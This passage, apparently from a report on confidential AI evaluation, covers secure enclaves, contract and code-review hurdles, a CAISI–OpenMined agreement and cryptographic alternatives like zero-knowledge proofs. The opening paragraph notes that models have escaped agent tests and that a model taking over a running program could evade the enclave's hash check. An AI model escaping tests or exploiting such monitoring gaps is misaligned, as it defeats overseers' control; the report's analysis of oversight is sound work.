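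Tests of AI agents add the risk that the model escapes. A model that tries to hack a practice network needs tools and many turns, and other models have broken out of such tests. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its test environment, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. That would need extra monitoring, because their procedure measures software as it loads, and a model that took over a program already running might leave the recorded hash unchanged. Keeping prompts secret in an enclave also makes it harder for the developer to watch the test for signs of trouble, which is a drawback when a model can attack other people's systems.

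Developers have reasons besides outside testing to improve enclave technology. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles and security risks for running models in enclaves generally. If developers start running their ordinary products in enclaves, testing models there will take much less special preparation.

### Contracts, code review and the CAISI agreement

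According to Trask and colleagues, the main obstacle is now getting people to sign legal agreements and review code, rather than computing time. Google's security, legal and engineering staff all worked on the Gemini tests. The 2024 trial took nearly half an hour for five rows of public data, even with everyone available at once. An evaluator with less than a week before a launch would need the contracts and most of the code ready in advance.

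Some of this work has to be done only once. If the developer and evaluator keep the same enclave software and a standard chat interface, they might only need to approve new prompts and weights for a second test. A change to the inference code would need another review, and developers change that code often. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) similarly calls for simpler bureaucratic procedures as well as better infrastructure.

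The US government has started to look into the method. On 27 March 2026, NIST's *Announcement* (2026) made public a research and development agreement between CAISI and OpenMined. They will use PySyft to study ways to evaluate AI when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential for commercial, data protection or national security reasons. NIST expects the results to inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI systems.

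The announcement doesn't name a developer or a model, and the agreement it describes gives CAISI no right to test any model. Its example of something to measure is how much AI raises workers' productivity, which is quite different from testing for help with weapons. CAISI already has confidential tests that it kept from Z.ai by running GLM-5.2 itself. Enclaves could let it use such tests on closed models too, if the developers agreed.

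Secure evaluation infrastructure also has some international support. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes it among its research priorities.

### Cryptography instead of trusted chips

Some cryptographic methods could protect secrets without relying on Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. With a zero-knowledge proof, one party can prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could publish a commitment to its weights (a fingerprint that doesn't reveal them), then run a prompt and prove that those weights produced the answer. The evaluator could check the proof without seeing the weights.

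A zero-knowledge proof lets the evaluator verify the results without seeing the model's weights, but it doesn't keep the prompts secret, because the developer has to see them to run the model.

Proofs are also slow to produce. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove a full calculation by a 13-billion-parameter model in just under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving one answer to each of AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts would take about 125 days on one machine. In 2025, another system, zkGPT, took less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a far smaller model. Proving is getting faster, but its overhead is still much higher than the 7% to 11% that an enclave added in ordinary use.

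Secure multi-party computation can hide the prompts as well. Several computers each hold scrambled pieces of the model and the prompt and calculate the answer together, without any of them seeing the whole. In 2023, a system called PUMA reportedly took about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so a 200-token answer would take nearly 17 hours. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations without decrypting the data, is also far too slow for testing a large model on thousands of prompts.

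Zero-knowledge proofs could be practical sooner for spot checks. A developer would commit to its weights and return all the answers, and the evaluator would then choose 100 at random for the developer to prove. If 5% of the answers had come from another model, the chance of catching at least one would be about 99.4%. At zkLLM's speed, the 100 proofs would take 25 hours for a 13-billion-parameter model, and much longer for a leading one. These systems also do the model's arithmetic in whole numbers, which alters the model slightly, so the developer would have to serve the altered version during the test for the answers to match.
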